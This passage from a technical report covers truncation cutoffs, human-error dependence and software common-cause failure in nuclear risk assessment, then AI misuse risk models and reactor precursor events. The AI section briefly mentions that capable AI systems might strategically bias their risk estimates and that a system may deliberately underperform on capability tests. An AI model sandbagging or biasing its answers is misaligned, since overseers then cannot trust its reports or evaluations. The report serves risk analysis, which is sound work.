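2. Solve the model with a high cutoff, such as 10⁻⁶, and lower it in steps toward the level where the total normally converges, such as 10⁻¹². If the computer can't get that far, reduce the error probabilities by 0.1 and try again, but don't go below 0.1.
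3. Find every combination of errors in the resulting cut sets, assess the dependence within each combination, and calculate its joint probability.
4. Solve the model again with starting values high enough to keep those combinations. Replace the starting values with the joint probabilities, and give errors that occur alone their ordinary values back.
5. Apply the cutoff to the corrected cut sets and run the decade test. If new combinations have appeared, return to step 3.

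Their example has three errors, A, B and C, with ordinary probabilities of 0.01, 0.0001 and 0.01, which multiply to 10⁻⁸. The dependence analysis leaves A at 0.01 but raises B to 0.5 and C to 0.06, which matches high dependence for B and low dependence for C in the table above. The joint probability is therefore 3 × 10⁻⁴.

To see what this does to a cut set, suppose the errors matter only after an initiating event that happens once in ten years, and only if a pump with a failure probability of 10⁻³ also fails. With a cutoff of 10⁻¹¹ per year, the results are:

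| Values used for A, B and C | Product of the three | Cut set frequency (per year) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻¹² | dropped |
| Starting values of 1 | 1 | 10⁻⁴ | kept |
| Joint probability | 3 × 10⁻⁴ | 3 × 10⁻⁸ | kept |

The corrected cut set is 3,000 times the cutoff. An analyst who solved the model with the ordinary values and only then looked for dependence would have missed it.

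Grobbelaar and colleagues have the program start the replacement in step 4 with the largest combinations of errors. The software allows only one correction per cut set, and a combination of two errors may be part of a combination of three. If the program corrected the pair first, the third error would keep the wrong value.

### How high is high enough

Starting values of 1 are the safest choice, but lower values can be enough. In the example, Grobbelaar and colleagues show that 0.067 is enough for each of the three errors, because it is the cube root of their joint probability, 3 × 10⁻⁴. The three starting values then multiply to the joint probability, so the solver drops the cut set only if it would have fallen below the cutoff anyway. An error that belongs to several combinations needs a value high enough for all of them.

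Kanda and colleagues tested this on the Shimane model, which has about 6,500 basic events. With a cutoff of 10⁻¹¹ and every starting value at 1, the run took about 140 minutes on a laptop. They could lower all the values to 0.7 without losing a cut set, but at 0.6 some disappeared. The limit is this high because the product of the starting values shrinks quickly when a cut set contains many errors. Five errors at 0.6 multiply to 0.08, but the correct figure is 0.1 if the first has an ordinary probability of 0.1 and the others always follow from it.

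They then calculated a separate value for each error from the roots of its joint probabilities. This took 38% of the original time, kept about 97% of the cut sets and gave a CDF about 1% below the figure from their final set of starting values. A further round of adjustment recovered the missing cut sets, but they knew which ones were missing only from the run with every value at 1. At cutoffs too low for that run to finish, they had no such list, and they left the problem to future work.

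### The cost in cut sets and time

Jung and colleagues measured the cost on a model taken from a real PRA, with 6,659 events, of which 134 are human errors. The cutoff was 10⁻¹⁰ throughout:

| Human error probabilities while solving | Cut sets | Combinations of errors found | Run time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 32,400 | 84 | 23 seconds |
| At least 0.1 | 1,495,524 | 1,343 | 84 seconds |
| At least 0.5 | 15,381,642 | 4,648 | 1,125 seconds |

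With ordinary values, the solver found one combination of four errors and none of five or six. With a minimum of 0.1, it produced 46 times as many cut sets but still no combination of six. With a minimum of 0.5, it found 22 combinations of six, but most of the 15 million cut sets would fall below the cutoff again once the analyst entered the joint probabilities. The run times don't include that step, which often takes longer than solving the model.

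Large models may be impossible to solve with high starting values. Grobbelaar and colleagues got 1.6 million cut sets from a model with 89 human errors, using starting values of 1 and a cutoff of 10⁻¹². For a model with 160 errors, they had to use lower starting values of 0.1 and a higher cutoff of 10⁻¹¹, and still had 24,331 combinations to assess.

High starting values and a low cutoff both increase the memory a calculation needs. With every human error probability set to 1, the laptop at Shimane could run the calculation at a cutoff of 10⁻¹² but failed at 10⁻¹³. An analyst who protects human errors this way may therefore have to accept a higher cutoff for everything else, including rare equipment failures whose probabilities are also uncertain.

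Analysts can avoid this by putting the dependence into the fault tree before solving it. Jung and colleagues define a new event for each combination of errors and give it the joint probability. If two errors have probabilities of 0.2 and 0.3 but occur together with a probability of 0.1, the tree gets a third event with a probability of 0.1 that causes both. The solver compares the correct probability with the cutoff from the start. On the same PRA model, this took 86 seconds and produced 1.4 million cut sets, which needed no correction afterward.

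Kim, Han and Kim (2023) also model dependence directly in the tree, partly because replacing events afterward makes it impossible to trace a finished cut set back through the original diagram. A newer method from EPRI (2026) splits each human error into three parts: the error on its own, dependence from known causes such as a shared procedure, and dependence from unknown causes. EPRI is still resolving review findings and says the method needs more testing for external hazards.

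With these approaches, analysts make the judgment earlier. The tree protects only the combinations someone has thought to include, so an analyst still needs a run with high values, or some other search, to find the rest. Jung and colleagues' solver can help by letting the new events combine with each other, which sometimes reveals a combination missing from the input.

### A minimum for several errors together

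Even after a dependence analysis, the joint probability of several human errors can be extremely low, so many analysts set a minimum. NUREG-1792, an NRC guide to good practice that EPRI quotes, suggests that the joint probability of all the human errors in one cut set should be at least about 10⁻⁵ unless the analyst can justify a lower figure. The guide suggests this minimum because a model leaves out rare causes that could defeat several actions at once, such as an operator having a heart attack.

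EPRI found no common practice when it asked US utilities about minimum probabilities for combinations of human errors. Three of the seven respondents reported no minimum, and the other four used values between 5 × 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁵, often with a lower minimum when the crew had more time. EPRI proposed 10⁻⁵ for errors with low dependence and 10⁻⁶ for those with very low dependence. It proposed no minimum for errors that meet its test of independence, which requires the crew to have successfully completed another action between the two failures. EPRI acknowledges that such limits rest on assumptions and expert judgment because the causes they stand for are unknown.

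A minimum protects a cut set only if it takes effect before truncation. In the example with errors A, B and C, the solver dropped the cut set because it used the ordinary product of 10⁻⁸, which is a thousand times below the NRC guide's suggested minimum. EPRI argues that a very unlikely human error remains visible even when its cut sets are truncated, because the event is still in the fault tree and would show up if the other failures became more likely. However, the event would show up only if the analyst solved the tree again.

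### When high values distort the results

A starting value that is useful while the solver is running becomes misleading if it stays in the results, which can happen when the final run produces a combination that nobody has analyzed. In Grobbelaar and colleagues' process, the errors in such a combination stay at 1, and they warn that this can skew the results. Jung and colleagues describe a milder treatment, in which the first error gets its ordinary probability and the others stay at 1. If two errors are independent, with a probability of 0.001 each, this milder treatment makes the pair's probability a thousand times too high.

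The errors also affect unrelated events. Suppose a model's true total is 10⁻⁶ per year, and one cut set that should contribute 10⁻⁹ is left at 10⁻⁶. The total doubles, so the FV of almost every other event halves. An event with an FV of 0.008 would drop to 0.004, below the NRC's threshold for significance.

Minimum joint probabilities are meant to stay in the model, so they distort its results permanently. EPRI reports that a minimum of 10⁻⁵ caused trouble in the NRC's process for grading safety problems at plants, particularly for shut-down reactors. Events that would have rated as very low risk moved up to "white", the next grade. At plants with many backup systems, the minimums could be among the largest contributors to risk. Engineers would also have nothing to fix, since the cause is by definition unknown. Hunter and colleagues list the use of a minimum joint probability among the key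 sources of uncertainty in their reference plant model.

To limit arguments over arbitrary numbers, EPRI suggests that the analyst raise the joint probability until the decision changes, then ask whether a value that high is believable. Suppose a plant modification is acceptable unless two errors occur together in more than one in a hundred accidents. Engineers may be able to agree that the errors are rarer than that, even if they can't agree whether the probability is 10⁻⁵ or 10⁻⁷. This is a good way to use a poorly known probability, provided truncation hasn't already removed the cut set.

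### Software in digital control systems

Many nuclear plants have replaced analog control and protection equipment with computers. Software fails when the plant produces a situation that the software's designers handled wrongly, rather than by wearing out as a pump does, and it fails again each time the situation recurs. Failure records are of limited use because serious failures are rare and because engineers correct the faults they find, so the version in service is no longer the one that failed.

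Analysts choose a software failure probability mostly by judgment, based on how carefully the developers specified, wrote and tested the program. Values around 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵ per demand are common for protection systems. To show with 95% confidence that a program fails less than once in 10,000 demands, engineers need about 30,000 tests without a failure, and about 300,000 for once in 100,000. The tests must also resemble the demands the program will face in real accidents, which is hard to establish for accidents that have never happened.

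Some engineers rely less on estimated failure probabilities. In one approach, they use the PRA to decide how much a digital system must reduce risk. They then use System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a hazard analysis method developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to find unsafe commands the system could give, and design controls against them.

Redundancy gives little protection against a software fault, because identical programs fail on the same input. Suppose a protection system has four identical channels and stops working if any three fail. If each channel's software fails with a probability of 10⁻⁴ and the analyst treats the failures as independent, the calculated probability of system failure is about 4 × 10⁻¹², and almost any cutoff would remove the cut sets. Analysts instead include a single common-cause event that disables every channel. At a probability of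 10⁻⁴, this event is 25 million times more likely than the independent failures combined. The guess enters the cut set only once, so the solver doesn't multiply it by itself.

Deciding how far the sharing extends is harder. A backup system may come from another supplier but use the same operating system, or engineers may have written both programs from the same mistaken specification. Suppose the main system's software fails with a probability of 10⁻⁵ and the backup's with 10⁻⁴. For an accident expected once a century, the cut set has a frequency of 10⁻¹¹ per year if the failures are independent. If a tenth of the main system's software failures also disable the backup, the frequency is 10⁻⁸. A cutoff of 10⁻¹⁰ would drop the first and keep the second, and analysts have hardly any data to check whether a tenth is right.

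High starting values would also work here. If a model has only a few software events, setting them all to 1 adds far fewer cut sets than setting a hundred human errors to 1. The analyst could then see which equipment failures would combine with a shared fault to cause an accident before deciding how likely the fault is.

### One uncertain estimate used twice

The state-of-knowledge correlation, described earlier, has a simple formula when two events share one uncertain estimate. If X is the unknown failure probability of two similar components, the average probability that both fail is:

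E(X²) = E(X)² + Var(X)

The first term on the right is the mean squared, which is what a solver calculates from average values. The second is the variance, which measures how uncertain the estimate is. Drouin and colleagues give the example of two valves, each with an average failure probability of 0.0015. Squaring the average gives 2.3 × 10⁻⁶, but the correct figure is 6.0 × 10⁻⁶, 2.7 times as much.

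Deng (2018), in *Sampling Size Issue in PRA Uncertainty Analysis*, calculates the same effect for two motor-driven pumps, using US industry data. The product of the averages is 1.94 × 10⁻⁸, and the true average is 5.81 × 10⁻⁸. If the pumps are needed after an initiating event with a frequency of 0.003 per year, the product of the averages gives a cut-set frequency of 5.8 × 10⁻¹¹ per year, and the true average gives 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁰ per year. An analyst who used the product of the averages with a cutoff of 10⁻¹⁰ per year would wrongly remove the cut set.

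The correction grows quickly with the uncertainty and with the number of events that share the estimate. For a lognormal distribution, the true average exceeds the product of the averages by these factors:

| 95th percentile divided by median | Two events | Three events |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.6 | 3.8 |
| 5 | 2.6 | 18 |
| 10 | 7.1 | 360 |

This has little effect on the total in most nuclear models. EPRI's *Treatment of Parameter and Model Uncertainty for Probabilistic Risk Assessments* (2008) reports that CDF increased by less than 10% in several sample models. One reason is that analysts already include common-cause failures of similar components, which usually matter more. In Deng's pump example, the common-cause probability is 9.3 × 10⁻⁶, about 160 times the corrected figure for the pair. EPRI notes that the effect can be large for accidents in which two valves rupture together and reactor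 coolant escapes into a connected system.

EPRI also gives a rule of thumb for cut sets with two such events. If the 95th percentile is three times the median, the correction changes the total by less than 10% as long as these cut sets contribute less than about 18% of it. If the 95th percentile is ten times the median, the limit is about 2%. An analyst who reads this share from a truncated list will underestimate it, because the cut sets that most need the correction may be missing. Drouin and colleagues mention one published method for handling this during truncation but say nobody has shown it to be practical for large PRAs.

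The variance matters most when the uncertainty is all or nothing. Suppose two safety systems use the same software, and engineers believe there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that it contains a fault that always makes it fail in a certain accident. If the fault exists, both systems fail, so their true joint failure probability is 10⁻⁴. Multiplying their average failure probabilities, which are 10⁻⁴ each, gives only 10⁻⁸. A starting value of 0.01 for each system, the square root of the joint probability, would keep the cut set on the list whenever its true frequency is above the cutoff.

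## How AI risk models estimate probabilities and choose scenarios

A nuclear analyst can protect a few events with doubtful probabilities from truncation by giving them high starting values. In an AI risk model, almost every probability is doubtful because there are few records of harm that investigators can trace to an AI system, so modelers rely on test scores and expert judgment. None of the procedures described here drops a scenario because its calculated probability is too low. Modelers exclude scenarios earlier, when they choose which ones to quantify.

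### A chain of attack steps

The research organization SaferAI has published a detailed method for estimating the risk of AI misuse. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, multiply four factors: how many attackers there are, how often each one tries in a year, how likely an attempt is to succeed, and how much damage a successful attempt does. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, applied the method to nine kinds of cyberattack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. The model for each kind gives an expected loss in dollars per year.

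The cyber models split the probability that an attack succeeds into steps. They use ATT&CK, a public catalog that groups attackers' behavior into 14 tactics, such as getting into a network or moving around inside it. The modelers leave out any tactic that has no clear way of making the attack fail. The attacker must succeed at all the others, so a fault tree would join them with an AND gate. Apart from a few places where an attacker can choose between techniques, each model is a single large cut set. Nine models of this kind produce too few combinations to need a cutoff.

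Experts estimate the probability that each tactic succeeds, assuming the previous one did. This avoids the mistake of treating dependent events as independent, which in a nuclear model makes a combination of operator errors look too unlikely. The models still treat the number of attackers as independent of the chance of success, although an easier attack should attract more attackers.

The modelers first estimate every factor for a world in which attackers get no real help from AI, using incident reports, case studies, and figures from police and security companies. These sources have large gaps because attackers rarely publicize their failures and victims often don't disclose breaches. One cybersecurity expert reviews each finished model. To test whether such a review works, Murray and colleagues falsified three of the twelve probabilities in a model, along with the reasoning behind them,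 and sent the model to a reviewer, who objected to all three. The result is encouraging, but the test involved one person and figures for attacks that already happen, so it provides little evidence of how well experts judge events that have never occurred.

The model represents AI capability using two sets of test problems. Cybench contains 40 hacking puzzles from competitions, and BountyBench contains 40 real software vulnerabilities. For each of five difficulty levels, the experts imagine that attackers have an AI system that can solve problems up to that level, and estimate the new value of each factor.

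To save effort, the modelers don't estimate how AI would change a step that already succeeds at least 85% of the time. This shortcut is much safer than dropping unlikely events, because AI can raise such a step's chance of success by a factor of at most 1/0.85, or about 1.18, and the chance that five such steps all succeed by at most 2.3. A step that now succeeds once in a thousand attempts could become a thousand times more likely to succeed, and the modelers still estimate AI's effect on it.

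### Nine experts, and five simulated ones

Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to estimate AI's effect on one scenario, ransomware attacks on small businesses. Each expert made 50 estimates, one for each of the scenario's ten factors at each of five levels of difficulty. For each estimate, they gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and how confident they were that the true value lay between those two. The group then met online to discuss the differences, and everyone estimated again.

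This takes weeks or months, so the other eight models have no human estimates of AI's effect. For those, the modelers prompted Claude Sonnet 4.5 to answer as five cybersecurity experts with different backgrounds. One human expert then checked the results for implausible values.

The human experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities, perhaps partly because a probability can't exceed 1. For quantities, the spread also grew as the test problems got harder. The modelers checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their estimates were far from the group average, as one would expect if they recognized that they might be wrong. The correlation was 0.8 for one expert and 0.08 for another, and averaged 0.38. One expert gave a value about a third of the figure for a world without AI, apparently overlooking that figure. Another gave the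 same estimate for all five levels of difficulty.

On the ransomware model, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average and never more than 15% away. Their estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. Multiplying the estimates together compounded these differences, so the increase in total risk calculated from the human estimates could be more than ten times the increase calculated from the simulated ones. If the same pattern holds elsewhere, the other eight models' risk estimates are too low.

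Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) also point out in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that using AI systems to estimate the risks of AI systems is circular, and that more capable systems might strategically bias their answers. Their paper draws on a workshop with 22 specialists in AI safety, cybersecurity, risk modeling and governance. They don't rule out simulated experts, since human experts are scarce, but they want people to oversee their use.

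### Why a best guess is often too low

People asked for a best guess tend to give the value they consider most likely, which can be far below the average when the range is lopsided. Suppose an expert thinks a group will probably make two attacks a year but could make anywhere from one to 60. Murray and colleagues estimate quantities by adding the lowest value, the highest value and four times the most likely value, then dividing by six. Here that gives an average of 11.5, nearly six times the best guess. If the number of attackers and the damage per attack were equally lopsided, multiplying the three best guesses would understate the expected loss by a factor of about 190.

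The SaferAI method avoids this error by fitting a range to each estimate and repeatedly drawing random values from it. Each draw uses a single expert's estimates for every step, which preserves the correlation between them. Suppose one expert gives each of three steps a probability of 0.1, and another gives each 0.01. Averaging the experts at each step and then multiplying gives 0.055³, or about 1.7 × 10⁻⁴. Multiplying each expert's probabilities first and then averaging gives 5 × 10⁻⁴, three times as much, because the first expert is more pessimistic about every step. The state-of-knowledge correlation in nuclear models has the same effect.

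In the human results for ransomware, a minority of very high simulated outcomes pulled the average total risk above at least three quarters of the outcomes. A cutoff applied to best guesses, or even to the median, could therefore remove a scenario whose average is well above the cutoff.

The simulated experts' estimates also show how much the range matters. In two of the nine models, estimated risk fell when attackers gained access to the best AI systems of late 2025. Part of the explanation offered was that unreliable tools would slow skilled attackers down. But the simulated experts also tended to give narrower, more symmetrical ranges than the original experts, which lowers the average even if the most likely value stays the same.

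### Wide bands and worst cases

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) presents a framework, PRA for AI, that gives up detail to cover a broader range of risks. Assessors go through a long list of the AI system's capabilities, areas of knowledge and means of acting on the world, and the parts of society it could harm. For each item, they write scenarios and trace the steps from the system to the harm. The number of steps varies, but a simple example has three: the system has a dangerous capability, someone misuses it, and the misuse causes harm.

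Each scenario gets one of nine likelihood bands instead of a single probability. The highest band runs from odds of 1:1 to 1:10, and the lowest covers anything rarer than one in a trillion. The seven bands between them span eleven orders of magnitude, so on average each covers a factor of nearly 40. A second scale has six levels of severity, and a table combines likelihood and severity into a risk level from 0 to 9.

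The evidence for a band can range from a safety test to a theoretical argument. For example, if testers got past a safety filter in 30% of attempts, assessors can use that figure as partial evidence for one step. Team members estimate separately, compare their reasons where their estimates differ widely, and adopt the highest estimate that still seems justified. The method's workbook was in its first user tests, and Wisakanto and colleagues leave it to later studies to measure how consistent different assessors are. They also warn that people have trouble telling one low probability from another.

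Bands don't stop such errors from multiplying. If assessors underestimate the probability of each of three steps by a factor of ten, their estimate for the scenario will be a thousand times too low, or about two bands. But unlike a cut set that falls below a solver's cutoff, the scenario stays in the log with the reasoning behind it, so a later reviewer can find and correct the mistake.

The summary at the end is less protective because it reports only the highest risk level of any scenario in each part of the list and doesn't add the scenarios up. This keeps a severe scenario from disappearing into an average, but it hides the combined risk of many small ones. Suppose 1,000 independent scenarios could each cause the same disaster with a probability of one in 100,000. The disaster would have a probability of about 1%, but the summary would rate it as if it had only one cause. A separate table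 in the workbook counts the scenarios at each risk level, so a careful reader could notice the problem.

The framework also resembles a cutoff based on the number of events. In its more thorough versions, assessors check how pairs of items on the list might interact. For combinations of three or more, they rely on known threats and their own imagination. This restriction is understandable, since 100 items form 4,950 pairs but 161,700 triples, but it could cause assessors to miss important combinations. Wisakanto and colleagues give the example of a system with strong reasoning, detailed knowledge of cybersecurity and privileged access to a network. The three together could allow sophisticated attack planning that no two of them would.

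### Bayesian networks

A Bayesian network is a diagram of events in which the probability of each event depends on the events that lead to it. SaferAI uses a simple one to represent its chain of attack steps. Jackson and colleagues summarize a separate 2026 proposal, by Jackson, Raman and other coauthors, that uses a fuller network to judge whether an AI-enabled cyber threat has become serious enough to require action, such as pausing a deployment. That network includes both defenses and attackers' abilities. The proposal's threshold is a level of risk at which someone must act, unlike a truncation limit, below which the software discards cut sets.

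A more detailed network needs more probabilities. An event with ten possible causes, each either present or absent, requires 1,024 of them, one for every combination. Where records are sparse, experts must supply most of these. A standard network also can't contain loops, so it can't directly represent attackers and defenders reacting to each other. Updating the network with new evidence can change the probability of any event in it, but can't add events that the modelers left out.

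The standard way to allow for missing causes in a network is to add a "leak" term, which is the probability that the outcome happens by a route that isn't in the diagram. Murray and colleagues set this term to zero for simplicity, while acknowledging that they haven't included every route. If the modeled routes have a combined probability of 0.001 and the missing ones 0.01, the answer is too low by a factor of 11. Any other value would also be a guess, but readers could see it and dispute it.

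### Nine scenarios from 560

SaferAI's modelers classified cyberattacks by attacker, target and type of attack, which gave 560 combinations. They reduced these to nine in consultation with four cybersecurity experts, before calculating any risk. Murray and colleagues list four rules for the selection:

| Rule | What it removes | What it could remove wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| Historical prevalence | attacks that have been rare | attacks that AI will make common |
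| Realism | attackers who lack the skill for the target | attackers to whom AI gives that skill |
| Expected effect of AI | attacks that AI should hardly change | attacks whose change nobody foresaw |
| No duplicates | attacks very similar to others on the list | attacks that differ in some important detail |

Nine out of 560 is better coverage than it sounds, because each model represents a group of similar attacks, and several cover a whole class of targets, such as banks, hospitals and technology companies. But the first two rules are a form of truncation, because they drop whatever seems improbable, with no stated cutoff and based on evidence from when attackers had little help from AI.

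The realism rule, for example, removes scenarios in which hobby hackers attack critical infrastructure, because they generally can't. Whether AI will enable them to do so is one of the main questions risk modelers should answer. Among the limits of their method, Murray and colleagues discuss the similar case of unskilled hackers who target the control systems of a uranium processing plant. The model would start with zero attackers and zero attempts, and multiplying zero by any effect of AI still gives zero, so the modelers would have to invent new numbers.

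The third rule relies on a guess at the same quantity the models are supposed to calculate. Its results can be checked for the nine scenarios that passed, but not for those it excluded. The modelers expected AI to make a noticeable difference in all nine, yet the estimated risk fell in two of them with the AI of the time. The narrow ranges from the simulated experts explain some of this, so it isn't clear proof that the guesses were wrong.

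A scenario left out at this stage is not modeled or given a probability, so it has no effect on the results. After an ordinary truncation, an analyst can go back to the full fault tree, but here the analyst would have to build a new model for each missing scenario. Outsiders can at least use the published classification to reconstruct the list of combinations and ask why a particular one is missing.

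Murray and colleagues acknowledge a bias toward attacks that have been common in the past. They tried to counter it by including a few novel elements, and they argue that entirely new kinds of attack probably make up a small part of the risk over the next 12 months. That argument is reasonable for a forecast of next year's losses, but it is less convincing when the same nine models estimate the effect of AI systems that can solve every test problem, because the historical record doesn't cover such systems.

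In Wisakanto and colleagues' method, assessors choose which pathways to pursue mainly by how severe the harm could be, so a low probability guess is less likely to exclude a catastrophic scenario. But they may stop following a pathway that looks mild at first and miss severe harm further along it. Assessors also decide for themselves when they have examined enough scenarios, though they must record their reasons.

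Some methods set a numerical limit on something other than probability. Murray and colleagues describe work by Rodriguez and others on AI-assisted cyberattacks, which measures how much AI reduces the resources needed for an attack's "bottlenecks". A step counts as a bottleneck if it takes at least 10% of the attack's estimated resources. A step that takes less would not qualify, even if it usually fails and stops most attackers.

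### What Europe's code asks for

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI applies its risk rules to providers of the most advanced models. According to Jackson and colleagues, it calls for these providers to model systemic risks (Measure 3.3) and estimate their size. The risks it names are cyberattacks, loss of control, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. SaferAI designed its method for all of these risks but has tested it in depth only on cyberattacks.

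The Code calls for "state of the art" methods without defining them, and Jackson and colleagues report that experts don't agree on what the state of the art is. An AI company therefore can't tell from the phrase how many scenarios are enough. Analysts using the American nuclear standard at least have its 5% example of convergence.

A company could apply the idea behind the decade test by adding another nine scenarios to the first nine and seeing how much the total rises. This would be expensive with human experts, and it would share the original test's weakness, since the added scenarios might also miss the important ones. It would still be more informative than a single untested list.

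The workshop participants found no objective criterion for when a set of scenarios is sufficient, even in cybersecurity, where good classifications exist. Jackson and colleagues conclude that many current methods in effect give a lower bound on risk. That is enough for some purposes, such as deciding which defense to improve first, but not for showing that a system is safe or that its risk is below a legal limit. Calling the result a lower bound also assumes that the estimates for the included scenarios aren't too high.

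### Are rough numbers better than none?

Modelers argue that putting a specific number on an assumption opens it to criticism. If two experts both say that AI will "significantly" help attackers, they may not notice that one means 20% and the other means tenfold. A number can also turn out to be wrong, so if a model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and losses stay flat, its builders know to review it. Murray and colleagues claim no more than this for their results and advise against basing decisions on the exact figures.

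Critics doubt that probabilistic risk assessment suits AI. Engineers can describe most of the ways equipment in a nuclear plant or an aircraft can fail. No such list exists for general-purpose AI systems, because people keep finding new uses for them and the systems can find new ways to reach a goal. Wisakanto and colleagues accept that nobody can list every way AI could cause harm, but they think a systematic search will find threats that assessors would miss if they tested only for familiar ones. Several workshop participants were also skeptical of adding detail when data is poor, because a complicated model can look more accurate than it is.

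Correlation is a problem for both sides. An AI system that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at helping that software avoid detection, so the steps of an attack become easier together. A model with five factors has ten pairs that might be correlated, and one with ten factors has 45. SaferAI partly addresses this by basing all the estimates on the same level of AI ability.

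But the tests may understate that ability, either because the testers didn't try hard enough or because the system deliberately did badly. Murray and colleagues describe this as a common cause that would lower the estimates in every model at once. If it made each of five steps look half as likely as it really was, the attack would be 32 times as likely as calculated. None of the nine models includes this common cause as an event.

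Jackson and colleagues recommend building several models with different structures and comparing them. Two models might give very different estimates of yearly damage but the same ranking of which defense would prevent more of it, and a decision-maker could act on that ranking. The shared ranking is weaker evidence if the modelers chose both sets of scenarios from the same past attacks.

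## Accidents and incidents caused by combinations judged unlikely

When a combination of failures that looked improbable actually happens, investigators can go back to the risk model and ask why nobody saw it coming. There are three possible explanations:

| Explanation | In the fault tree? | On the saved list? | What could have helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never modeled | no | no | a wider search for ways to fail |
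| Truncated | yes | no | a lower cutoff or higher starting values |
| Underestimated | yes | yes | better probabilities |

An oversight can be blamed on the cutoff only if the combination was truncated. To check, an investigator needs the fault tree as it stood before the event, the cutoff and the saved list of cut sets. If the combination is missing from the list but appears when the solver runs again with a lower cutoff, truncation removed it. Event reports mostly describe what broke and how people responded, so they seldom show whether the combination was truncated. A combination can also be truncated because a guessed probability was too low.

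### Precursors at US reactors

The NRC has run the Accident Sequence Precursor program since 1979. Its staff read reports of events at nuclear plants and calculate how likely core damage was, given what had already failed. When engineers discover a fault before it causes trouble, the staff calculate how much it raised the probability of core damage. They call an event a precursor if the result is at least one in a million, and a significant precursor if it is at least one in a thousand. One aim is to provide a partial check on the accident scenarios in PRAs.

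*Status of the Accident Sequence Precursor Program* (Reyes, 2006) reports on 137 precursors from fiscal years 1996 to 2005. About 36% of them (roughly 49) involved an initiating event or failure mode that the plant's own risk model did not explicitly include. Some of these gaps may be minor. For example, a PRA can include the loss of a backup cooling line without listing silt as a cause, and Reyes lists an event at the Watts Bar plant in which silt blocked such a line. A later annual NRC report found no new component failure modes or mechanisms in a decade of data, which suggests that the plants' models had omitted problems engineers already knew about.

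The 36% figure concerns combinations that were never modeled. The other 88 or so precursors could include both truncated and retained combinations, and the count doesn't separate them.

Reyes also compares the CDFs from PRAs with a rate found by adding up the precursors' probabilities and dividing by the years of reactor operation. The two agree to within an order of magnitude, which is some reassurance that the omissions did not make the PRAs' totals wildly wrong. But six of the 137 precursors contribute 68% of the sum, so a few more or fewer rare events would change it considerably. The check is also not fully independent, because NRC staff use a PRA model to estimate how likely the remaining failures were.

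The estimated probability of core damage can depend heavily on that model. In 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, 18 months before a similar valve stuck open in the Three Mile Island accident. Analysts in about 1982 put the probability of core damage in the Davis-Besse event at 0.07, but the NRC's current estimate is about 0.001. The National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004) notes that analysts acknowledged the early event trees were inadequate. If estimates for a well-documented event can differ 70-fold, it is hard to show that an earlier PRA had underestimated the risk.

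Truncation could also hide precursors. To analyze an event, NRC staff in effect set the failed equipment's probability to 1. If they did this on a saved list from which truncation had removed the relevant cut sets, the event's score could fall below one in a million, and it would not be counted as a precursor.

### One shared circuit

In January 2005, the operators of Crystal River 3, a reactor in Florida, found a weakness in its electrical protection. Six days later, the operators of the two LaSalle reactors in Illinois found the same weakness. Emergency equipment at a nuclear plant draws power from separate safety buses, so a fault on one leaves another working. At both plants, the relays protecting these buses shared a power metering circuit, which made them vulnerable to a single failure. The weakness dated from design changes made between 1990 and 1992. NRC staff estimated that it raised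 the probability of core damage by 5 × 10⁻⁶ at each reactor, counting at most one year of exposure.

Reyes lists this combination among the failure modes missing from the plants' PRAs, so a cutoff could not have removed it.

Whether an accident sequence counts as truncated or never modeled can depend on how an investigator describes it. Suppose a PRA treats the failures of two buses as independent, each with a probability of 10⁻⁴, after an initiating event expected once a century. If core damage also requires a pump failure with a probability of 0.01, the cut set has a frequency of 10⁻¹² per year, and a cutoff of 10⁻¹¹ removes it. If a shared metering circuit that the PRA omits disables both buses with a probability of 10⁻⁵, the true frequency is about 10⁻⁹ per year. An investigator who looks for "both buses fail" will find it in the fault tree and conclude that the sequence was truncated,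 while one who looks for "the metering circuit fails" will conclude that it was never modeled.

The fault had also gone unnoticed for more than a decade. Discovered faults of this kind made up 69% of the precursors, and about half of those had begun before the ten-year period. Long-lasting faults are much more likely to overlap than short ones. If three unrelated faults each last one week in ten years, the chance that all three are present on a given day is about 7 × 10⁻⁹. If each lasts five years, the chance is one in eight.

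Several such faults overlapped at Davis-Besse in 2002. *Status of the Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program* (Reyes, 2005) describes corrosion of the reactor vessel's head, debris that could have blocked the emergency sump, and a design flaw in the high-pressure injection pumps. The NRC estimated that these faults together raised the probability of core damage by 0.006, and classified the event as a significant precursor because they existed at the same time.

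### Storms and floods

Siu, Gifford and colleagues (2018), in *Qualitative PRA Insights from Operational Events*, compared ten storm and flood incidents with the way PRAs treat such hazards. The incidents occurred between 1981 and 2014 at plants in the United States, Britain, France and Taiwan. Siu and colleagues described what the incidents had in common but did not score how well a PRA represented each one, so the study has no figure comparable to the 36%.

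In several of the incidents, one storm threatened a plant in more than one way, through wind, salt spray, flooding or debris. Storms also damaged things that PRAs usually leave out, such as lighting, communications, vehicles and spare parts. When Hurricane Andrew hit the Turkey Point plant in Florida in 1992, the site lost outside power for days and contact with the outside world for about a day. The staff had prepared for days and kept the reactors safe, but they had to clean the cooling water strainers every hour to keep debris from blocking them. A PRA that treats these problems as independent would give their combination a very low probability, although a single hurricane caused them all.

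In 2014, heavy rain entered a reactor building at the St. Lucie plant, also in Florida, through conduits that lacked the required flood barriers. The barriers had been missing since modifications in 1978 and 1982, and inspectors had overlooked the gaps in 2012. PRAs usually treat standby equipment as failing at random, but a missing barrier is absent every time it rains. Siu and colleagues suggest that analysts may need to reconsider how they model such faults.

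Precursor scores can understate events like these. The NRC's calculation allows for further independent equipment failures but not for a worse storm, so a flood that stops just short of vital equipment may look minor. Siu and colleagues stress that their ten cases show what is possible but don't indicate how likely it is.

### AI models that reached real systems

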